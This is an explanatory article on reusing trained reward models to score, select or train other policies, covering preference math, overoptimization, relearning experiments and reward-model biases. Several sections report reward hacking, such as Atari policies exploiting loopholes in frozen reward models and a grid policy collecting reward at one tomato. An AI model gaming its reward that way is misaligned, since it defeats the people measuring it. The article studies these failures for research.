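# Reusing a trained reward model to score, select or train a different policy

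## What a reward model learns, and three ways to reuse it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Language model developers use it where no program can check the answer, for example to judge whether a summary is clear or a piece of advice is tactful. It comes from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning generally, a policy is any rule for choosing actions. Here it means any language model or other agent that is being trained or whose outputs are being scored or selected.

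*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

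The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Four ranked outputs give six pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs, then used it to train the policy. Most of the ranked outputs came from earlier versions of that policy, so the text the reward model later scored was similar to its training data. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of good answers and training on tasks with checkable results. Reward models are also available as free downloads, and a developer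 who downloads one usually has a different policy from the one whose outputs the annotators compared.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as p = eʳ, the chance depends only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and two outputs y₁ and y₂:

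P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%.

The network that computes r is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where y⁺ is the output that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one that the annotator rejected:

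loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher than the other output, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. In the second case, the training step moves the two scores towards the right order.

### What the comparisons leave open

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every score:

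r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

r and r′ predict the same preferences and have the same loss, so no number of preference pairs can distinguish them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls this a well-known under-specification of preference models of this kind.

If two answers to the same prompt score 3 and 2, the first is better according to the reward model. If one answers a tax question and the other is a poem, the data do not determine what the gap means. They also do not determine what a threshold such as "keep everything above 2.5" means. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt avoids this problem. In principle, training avoids it too, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that r and r′, which differ only by the prompt-dependent term c(x), have the same optimal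 policy under the usual training objective. When a developer compares two policies by average score, c(x) cancels only if both answered the same prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. This sets one constant for the whole reward model but doesn't adjust the separate constant for each prompt.

In practice, the per-prompt constants are far from random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest reward model scores. Human annotators had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With raw scores from six open reward models, the kept answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted each prompt's typical score, which they estimated from separate reference answers. This left the order within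 each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall came from a reward model trained only on pairs, with a loss that ignores the constant. Its raw scores were evidently higher on prompts where the answers were better overall. A threshold across prompts can therefore work, but the preference data do not guarantee it, so a developer would have to check it against outside ratings.

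Comparisons between two reward models are even less reliable, because the scale of the scores also varies. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the average score gap on one measure of occupational bias was 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another. Most of that difference reflects the models' different scoring scales.

### Outputs that nobody compared

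The loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so it constrains scores only on the kinds of output those pairs contain, and the scores for other kinds of output are extrapolations.

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Policy A writes short answers, some of 40 words and some of 60. The extra 20 words usually contain a step that the shorter answer leaves out, and annotators pick the longer answer 73% of the time. A reward model that gives one point per 20 words reproduces this rate. It scores the longer answer 3 and the shorter one 2, and a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. This reward model would look sound on new pairs from policy A.

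Now a developer uses the reward model on policy B, whose answers are long and padded. One answer gets to the point in 120 words. Another takes 300 words, restates the question twice and adds nothing. Annotators would prefer the first, but the reward model gives it a score of 6 and gives the padded answer 15. That nine-point gap corresponds to a predicted chance above 99.9% that the padded answer wins, so the reward model is not only wrong but far more confident than it ever was on A's answers. It couldn't learn to separate length from completeness from A's data, because A's longer answers were also more complete.

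Real reward models pick up such shortcuts too. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how one trained on a popular public preference dataset exploits surface cues that predict the chosen answer in that dataset. Using these cues lowers the loss, so ordinary training doesn't discourage it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models lose accuracy when the questions change in subject or difficulty, or when the reasoning changes format.

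Outputs are on-policy if they were sampled from the policy in question and off-policy if they were sampled from other models. The training pairs in the example are on-policy for A and off-policy for B. *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) instead uses these terms for whether the reward model and the policy were both built from the same chain of checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). Lineage is a better word for that chain, because a reward model can share a lineage with a policy and still have learned from other models' outputs.

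### Proxy reward, gold reward and distance

A reward model's score is called the proxy reward, and the true quality it stands in for is called the gold reward. Measuring true quality would take many human judgments, so experimenters often use the score of a stronger reward model as the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised a policy harder against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

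Overoptimization means pushing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for the range where true reward strictly falls as proxy reward rises. It also notes that later work found the same pattern of true reward rising and then falling in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

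Researchers measure how far a policy has moved with the KL divergence. If π₀ is the policy at the start and π the policy now, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y sampled from π, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero when the two give every output the same probability, and it grows as π favours outputs that π₀ rarely produced. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate.

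That reasoning assumes that the policy starts out producing such outputs, which may not be true with a borrowed reward model. The penalty keeps policy B near its own starting point, but the comparisons came from A, so B could stay very close to that point and still get unreliable scores from the first step.

### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure accuracy

Developers choose among finished reward models mostly by benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed test set on which the reward model ranks the better output first. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used test of this kind. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. The core set has 2,985 items on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth category uses older preference datasets and has half the weight of the others. Accuracy on those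 datasets tops out at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree, so the core items favour pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in the code. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues) puts one correct answer among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. In one domain, Ties, a prompt has several right answers, as when it asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the score depends on whether all of them beat all the wrong ones and by how much.

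Both benchmarks compare answers within a prompt, so neither can detect a badly placed c(x). Their answers also come from a fixed collection of models, so nearly all of them are off-policy for a new policy. In the example above, the length rule would have scored well on a benchmark full of short answers.

### Scoring, selecting and training

The three ways of reusing a reward model differ mainly in how hard they press on its errors.

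Scoring puts the least optimization pressure on the reward model. The outputs already exist when the reward model grades them, so a wrong grade doesn't change them. It can still mislead whoever reads the grades. The length rule, for example, would rank policy B above policy A regardless of the quality of their answers. If the developer then filters a dataset by score, the pressure rises somewhat, because the filter favors outputs whose scores are too high.

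In selection, the usual procedure is best-of-n: sample n outputs from a policy and keep the one with the highest score. The winner owes its place partly to quality and partly to error in its favour. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings only

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

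points of gold reward on average, which is half a point if the two variances are equal. Noise of this kind slows the gain but can never reverse it. The fall that they observed must have another cause, and errors that grow with the score, like those of the length rule, would be one candidate. Selection does have a natural limit, since it can only choose among outputs that the policy already writes. For mathematics and other long reasoning, developers often select with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, where an outcome reward model scores only the whole.

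Training removes that limit because the policy changes after every batch and then generates the next one. If longer answers score higher, B's answers will lengthen until they are longer than anything B wrote before and much longer than anything the annotators saw. Training also depends on reward variance, not just on correct ranking. Reward variance is how widely the scores spread over the outputs that one policy is likely to give to one prompt. The most direct test of a reward model in this role is relearning, in which researchers freeze a learned reward and train a fresh policy on it.

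Scoring, selecting and training are ordered by how far each use can go, but a particular case may well depart from that order. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and they warn against comparing the two methods by that measure. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, which probably exploits a reward model's errors more than the first few steps of a training run do.

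## Why a learned reward can fail a newly trained policy

A reward model can look good because the policy trained alongside it behaves well, even if a different policy could not learn the same behaviour from it. Relearning tests this directly by training a fresh policy on the frozen reward model. Researchers have mostly run this test in video games and simulated robots, where the simulator supplies the exact gold reward.

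### How relearning works

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the policy that learns together with the reward model the sampler, and the fresh one the relearner. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The sampler, which starts out acting at random, moves around in the environment, and the researchers cut its behaviour into short clips.
2. An annotator compares pairs of clips. Here the annotator is a program that draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, using the gold reward.
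3. The researchers fit the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
4. The sampler trains on the current reward model for a while and then supplies new clips. Steps 1 to 4 repeat many times.
5. The researchers freeze the reward model.
6. They train a relearner on it from random initial weights and measure the result by the gold reward.

The reward model in these tasks scores each step of behaviour, whereas a language model's reward model usually scores a whole answer. A clip's score is the sum of its step scores, and the Bradley–Terry model compares these sums.

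Earlier work typically stopped at step 4 and reported how well the sampler did. But the sampler trains on a long series of reward models, and between versions the annotator judges the sampler's recent behavior. By the end, the reward model may only need to keep a competent policy competent. The relearner, however, starts out incompetent and trains only on the final version.

### Too few comparisons of bad behaviour

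McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose gold reward depends on forward speed and effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, which was 20,000 steps in the runs with 1 million total steps and 160,000 in those with 8 million. For each total, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model, giving 50 relearning runs.

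With a larger budget, the samplers performed better but the relearners did worse. A developer who chose among these reward models by how well their samplers performed would therefore have tended to pick the worst ones to reuse.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons explain this. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step run, the clips were concentrated where the gold reward was high, because the sampler learned to run well early and kept supplying clips of good running. The clips in an example dataset from the 1-million-step run covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons between fast runs and slightly faster ones has learned little about whether a clumsy first step is better than lying on the ground and kicking, and a relearner spends its early training on choices of that kind.

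This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that longer training of the sampler harmed the reward model in some other way. The researchers did not, for example, add clips of bad running to the 8-million-step dataset to see whether the relearners recovered.

The budget effect also did not appear in a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner. Relearners there did slightly better than their samplers, and extra training for the sampler did not hurt them, even though the learned reward moved further from the gold reward after about 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues measured this with EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and certain other differences that leave the best policy unchanged. They suggest that small grids leave little room for partial failure, since the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward or explores so little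 that reward learning collapses. Another possible reason is that they calculated the relearner's policy directly, so it had no clumsy early stage for the reward to guide.

Newer evidence on coverage comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested learned rewards in a simulated recommender system. The experiment suppressed each task's preferred genre by increasing amounts, which pushed new policies into situations that were rare in the original data. For two of the methods compared, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of the policy's time spent outside that data. A third method, LowRank, showed no significant decline. Poor training can't explain the drop, because the simulator was small enough to compute the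 new policies exactly. The result supports the idea that rewards fail where data are missing, but it covers only final policies, not how a new policy behaves during training.

### False high scores

A reward model can also fail by giving a high score to something bad. McKinney and colleagues show this in a 20-by-20 grid called "stay inside", in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside half from an outside half. The gold reward favours staying inside, and the sampler usually does, so few comparisons involve the outside and the reward model's scores there are close to arbitrary. If one outside cell scores higher than every inside cell, the best policy under the learned reward is to go to that cell and stay there.

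Over 20 seeds, some relearners trained on a single reward network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was instead the average of five networks, each fitted to a resampled version of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with either reward, so evaluating them alone would have missed the improvement.

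A hypothetical example shows why averaging has this effect. Suppose the inside cells score 10, and each of 200 outside cells gets a random score with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The highest outside score is about 11 on average, which is enough to make the relearner go outside. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, to about 1.8, and the highest outside score falls to about 5. The outside scores are still wrong, but the highest is now below the inside cells' 10. Real networks share some mistakes, so averaging would usually help less.

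Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had found false high scores five years earlier in more complicated environments. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies on nine Atari games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. For each game they took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it and trained a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside their reward models, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The comparison even favoured the frozen reward models, since each came from the best run and the benchmark was the average over runs.

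In those three games, the predicted reward climbed during training while the game score collapsed, because the new policy had found loopholes in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues saw similar episodes during joint training, but they were temporary because the reward model was still being corrected, which stops once it is frozen. When a policy started to exploit a loophole, clips of the exploit appeared among the comparisons, the annotator marked them down, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewarded the exploit.

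Most of these experiments, including the frozen-reward test, used a program that labelled clips by the true game score, so careless human labels did not cause the loopholes. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned against true reward, the two generally agreed well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. A reward model can thus assign about the right total to normal play and still get the timing wrong. If it rewards approaching a key instead of taking it, a policy can approach the key again and again. Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100.

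*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a loophole in a learned reward. A policy moves around a grid and should water every tomato, and the gold reward counts only the first visit to each one. After 1,800 comparisons, a standard reward model had learned to reward the policy whenever it entered a tomato's cell. This agreed with the comparisons, in which visiting more tomatoes always beat visiting fewer. But a policy trained on the learned reward stayed at a single tomato and collected reward there indefinitely.

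More comparisons do not necessarily help if they come from the wrong behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, noisy labels and partly hidden states all make a reward model more likely to learn the wrong thing. Optimising such a reward tends to push the policy away from the behaviour in the training data. For the conference version, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, and these models ranked unseen pairs accurately. Policies trained on them still performed very badly by the gold reward, yet the learned rewards scored them higher than policies trained on the gold reward.

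### Wrong scores that do no harm

A wrong reward does not always ruin the policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a grid with a goal block that appears at random in one of two corners. The gold reward is 1 when the policy covers the block and 0 otherwise. They fitted a reward model to the exact reward values, which is much easier than learning from comparisons, and then tested it on hand-made scenes to see what it had learned. Its rule was "if a goal block is visible, output 0, otherwise 1". This works perfectly in the training data because the block is invisible only when the policy is standing on it.

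The researchers then put a block in each corner. One block was now always in view, so the learned reward never reached 1. It gave about 0 when the policy stood on a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere, so goals still scored highest. Policies trained on these distorted scores earned almost the same gold reward as policies trained on the gold reward itself.

Michaud and colleagues also say this reward would fail if the environment contained an object that removes every goal block when touched, though they did not test this. The learned reward would lead the policy straight to that object, and the policy would earn nothing. So the two-corner result owes more to luck in one particular environment than to a sound reward.

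In the Atari game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that the reward model relied heavily on the score display. When they removed the display, the model's output became much noisier. A policy trained on that noisy output still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was present. Policies trained on the gold reward scored 934 without the display and 1,746 with it, so the learned reward was clearly worse for training in both conditions.

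Realistic behaviour is another poor guide to whether a reward will train a new policy. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. A simple linear reward produced the most realistic routes, while two other rewards, which were more flexible, produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. The researchers then froze the rewards and trained new policies from scratch. Policies trained on the flexible rewards reached their destinations in about 59% of episodes, and the linear reward did worst. The flexible rewards had also been better at predicting a captain's next move, but better prediction did not in general go with better retraining. The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough to judge a learned reward.

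### New seeds and longer training

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a different way of building rewards would avoid the failures that McKinney and colleagues reported. Their method starts from a reward function that a person wrote by hand and learns a correction to it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

Each round of repair trains a policy on the current repaired reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the trained policy has found a loophole, the comparisons are likely to expose it, which allows a correction that a frozen Atari reward model never received. The training loss favours lowering the scores of bad behaviour and discourages changes where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly.

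After the repairs, the researchers used the final rewards to train new policies with three different random seeds in simulations of traffic control, pandemic lockdown policy and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Training for the usual length produced near-optimal policies in all three tasks. When the researchers kept training well past that length, performance stayed level or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task, called glucose monitoring.

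The most likely reason is that a policy with much more training found behaviour that none of the shorter-trained policies had shown, so no comparison had covered it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. This is sensible, but it implies that the repaired reward is reliable only up to a limited amount of optimisation.

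The test may also have been easier than the one in HalfCheetah. During the repair, every policy in these three tasks started from the reference policy's weights rather than random ones. If the retrained policies did too, they skipped most of the incompetent early stage that worried McKinney and colleagues. A language model that trains on a borrowed reward model also skips most of this stage, because it already writes fluent answers when training begins. A lack of guidance for incompetent policies should therefore matter less to it than false high scores, which it can still find later in training.

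### Is it a learned reward at all?

McKinney and colleagues argue from relearning failures that if a reward only works for its own sampler, the method that produced it has not really learned a reward function. At most, they say, it has learned a policy from preferences with the help of a reward model. They accept that this may not matter to someone who keeps the sampler and discards the reward model.

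*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for learning a reward. Imitating an expert can be enough in the setting where the expert was observed, but a reward lets a developer train a policy for a new setting. A reward that can't be used to train a new policy seems less useful because it loses this advantage over imitation.

Relearning is harder to interpret as a test of what a reward model has learned. Michaud and colleagues point out that when a policy fails, the learned reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to find a policy that scores well under it. One way to tell is to score the failed policy and a successful one with the learned reward. If the failed policy gets the higher score, the reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues found this, and the rising predicted rewards in Atari suggest the same. If the failed policy gets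 the lower score, the reward may rank the two correctly and still be a poor training signal. The HalfCheetah learning curves show only gold returns, so they don't establish which of these happened.

A function can also train new policies well without being the gold reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people often judge a clip by the quality of its decisions, not by the reward collected in it. Imagine two clips in a maze where each step costs one point. Both last two steps and so cost the same, but one heads for the exit and the other away from it. Most people would prefer the first. A model fitted to such preferences approximates what reinforcement learning calls the optimal advantage:

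A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward an ideal policy expects from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total it expects if it first takes action a and then acts ideally. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones.

Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. It should also be easier to learn from, because each score immediately shows how much worse an action is than the best one. But if estimation errors make the learned values around a loop of states add up to more than zero, a policy can gain reward by repeating the loop forever.

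The label "learned reward" is too imprecise to describe the evidence. The CoinFlipGoal reward of Michaud and colleagues, which depended on visible blocks, passed a relearning test even though its rule was wrong. An exact advantage function would pass without being the gold reward, and the repaired insulin reward passed until training ran too long. A claim that a reward model can be reused needs to include the new policy's starting point, training environment and length of training.

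## Scoring other models' outputs

A reward model that would train a policy badly can still grade finished answers well, because grading only requires it to rank the kinds of answers that existing models write.

### From scores to a ranking

To compare several language models, a developer gives them the same prompts and scores each answer separately with the reward model. For any two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score wins. The developer then calculates each model's win rate, or ranks all the answers to each prompt and averages each model's ranks. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for automated judges, also treats the higher-scored of two answers as the reward model's choice.

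Average scores and win rates can give different results. Suppose model A scores one point higher than model B on two prompts and five points lower on a third. A wins two prompts out of three, but its average score is one point lower. Win rates and ranks limit the effect of a single extreme score and allow comparisons between reward models that score on different scales, but they count a narrow win the same as a large one.

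Developers also use the same scores to filter training data. Malik and colleagues describe rejection sampling, in which a language model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best ones become data for further training. The survey by Liu and colleagues also covers a finer-grained version for reasoning problems, in which the reward model filters individual steps as well as whole solutions.

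Reward models are also used in routing, where a router sends each prompt to one of several models, often to save money on easy prompts. The router has to choose before any of the models has answered. *IPR* (2025) describes a router that learns to predict, from the prompt alone, how Skywork-Reward, a popular open reward model, would score each model's answer. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) studies the same kind of prediction with three small reward models and 4,000 prompts.

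A router trained this way also learns the reward model's errors. *IPR* presents the clear gaps between candidate models' scores, typically 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, as an advantage. But a reward model that consistently overrates one model's style would also produce clear gaps. *Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery* (2026), which routes among 11 models, uses a newer Skywork reward model as its standard of quality but also reports each task's own metric. The task metrics are more informative because they don't depend on the scores the router learned from.

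### Agreement with votes and with rankings

A reward model can be poor at predicting individual human votes and still rank models well. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured both abilities as part of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They used 16,038 comparisons, covering 20 models and judged by 6,120 people, from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. For each reward model, they calculated how often it agreed with a human vote, excluding ties, and how closely its ranking of the 20 models matched the human ranking.

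They measured the match between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If dᵢ is the number of places by which model i differs between two rankings of n models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The last column of the table gives the root mean square of the dᵢ, which expresses the correlation as a difference in places. For two unrelated rankings of 20 models, this would typically be about eight places.

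| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Spearman correlation | Typical error in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 | 4.8 |
| Length only (the longer answer wins) | 59.8% | 0.34 | 6.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1.7 |

Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 67% of the votes but ranked most models within two or three places of their human rank. The 67% is better than it seems because voters disagree with each other. Even the best judge in the test, an ensemble of large language models, agreed with only 69% of votes.

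In the bottom two rows, the length rule agreed with more votes than the Skywork reward model did, yet its ranking was far worse. This is probably because the Skywork model's errors were spread fairly evenly across all 20 models, whereas the length rule's errors always favoured the same ones.

### What averaging removes

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose voters prefer a model's answers in a share p of its comparisons, and the reward model agrees with each vote with probability a, whichever model wrote the answers. The model's win rate according to the reward model is then

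w = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p) = ½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½)

If a is two thirds, then 2a − 1 is one third, and a model that wins 60% of human votes gets a win rate of 53.3%. The errors move every model's win rate towards 50% but don't change the order of the models. Each model in PPE appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so w varies by chance by roughly 1.25 percentage points, and a lead of 3.3 points is usually detectable.

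If the reward model also favours long answers, this might add 5 points to the win rate of one wordy model. More comparisons would reduce the chance variation but not this bias. Because random errors have reduced real differences to a third, the 5-point bonus would move the model as far up the ranking as a 15-point rise in its human win rate.

The same calculation explains why a high rank correlation is little evidence that a reward model can separate models of similar quality. If voters prefer one model 52% of the time and another 50%, the reward model's win rates differ by only 0.7 points, which is less than the chance variation. The 20 models in PPE varied enough in quality for most of the order to be clear, but it is harder to tell whether this week's version of a model is slightly better than last week's.

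A high correlation on one kind of prompt also doesn't guarantee a high correlation on another. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared language models as judges of marketing ideas with panels of human experts, and the rank correlation was typically 0.35 or lower. Changing the judge often changed the order of the models. These judges were prompted language models, not reward models, but the averaging argument applies to both. A reward model that ranks finished models well also may not be good for training new ones. When Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine of the reward models, the rank correlation had almost no relation to how well the policies performed.

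### Higher ranks for related models

A reward model might systematically score answers from related models too highly, including those from its base model, the language model it was trained from. Malik and colleagues tested this with 977 prompts and answers from eight models. They compared reward models built on Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI.

Because each reward model scores on its own scale, the researchers ranked the eight answers to each prompt by score and averaged the ranks over all prompts. Then, for each model's answers, they compared the average ranks from the three groups of reward models.

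This design does not require the eight models to be equally good. For example, Qwen's answers might really be better than Llama's. Llama-based reward models give Qwen's answers an average rank of 3.0 and Llama's 4.0, while Qwen-based ones give them 2.7 and 4.4. Both groups rank Qwen's answers higher, as they should if those answers are better. But each group ranks answers from its own model family higher than the other group does, and a difference in quality can't explain that, because both groups ranked the same answers.

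The real reward models showed a slight but statistically significant lean of this kind, which remained when the researchers separated them by training data. The training data also had its own effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. Tulu's data includes answers written by a Tulu model, so the reward models trained on it had been trained on similar labeled text.

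The Tulu result also suggests that the lean comes partly from later training stages, and not only from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on general text. Tulu and the Llama model in the test both started from the same pretrained Llama model, but Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based ones did.

The test has no gold reward, so it can't show whether Llama-based reward models overrate Llama's answers or the others underrate them. It also doesn't identify the cause. A reward model might respond to familiar phrasing, or it might favor the same content as its base model. Because ranks ignore the size of score gaps, the test can't show how often this preference would change a decision about which model to use. A developer who filters answers from several models with one reward model can still expect a slight surplus from models in the same family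 as the reward model.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured sensitivity to style more directly. For each answer, they calculated how probable its text was according to one language model, compared with the median for the other models in a panel of ten:

Δsₘ = sₘ − median of s over the other models

Here sₘ is the log probability of the answer per byte of text, and a high Δsₘ means the answer reads more like model m's writing than like the others'. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between Δsₘ and the reward was weak, averaging about 0.1 in size for all five reward models tested. For particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, which corresponds to 4 to 16% of the variation in reward ranks. The correlation was positive for some models' styles and negative for others. Δsₘ does not control for answer quality, so part of the correlation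 may arise because some models typically write better.

### Values inherited from pretraining

The base model also influences which values a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then checked how highly the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends").

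Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring answers still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3), while the top ten for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

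Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it levelled off a third of the way through and never closed. Before any reward training, the two language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, which is good evidence that the reward models inherited it.

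More training data helps, but the amount needed depends on the base model. In these experiments, narrowing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

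Single words are much shorter than the paragraphs that a reward model normally grades. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but nobody has yet shown how much the difference matters in full-length advice. If it does affect longer answers, two equally good answers to a question about a career change, one about independence and one about family, could swap ranks when a developer switches from a Llama-based reward model to a Gemma-based one. Benchmark accuracy wouldn't reveal this, since neither order is incorrect.

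### Length and formatting

Length is the best-documented bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies, covering the first language models trained with RLHF through current ones, that found reward models scoring longer answers higher regardless of content. On PPE comparisons where the shorter answer won, Athene-RM-70B's agreement with votes fell from 67% to 56% and its rank correlation from 0.93 to 0.44. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a similar test from newer Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was longer and at least as heavily formatted as the one they chose. Five open reward models agreed with these votes only 20 to 51% of the time.

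These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Both tests select comparisons by their outcome, so they contain unusually many votes where someone missed the merits of the longer answer. Even an unbiased judge would do worse than usual on them. *BiasReducer* also reports results on RM-Bench-Hard, which tests whether reward models put style above substance. The same five reward models averaged 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

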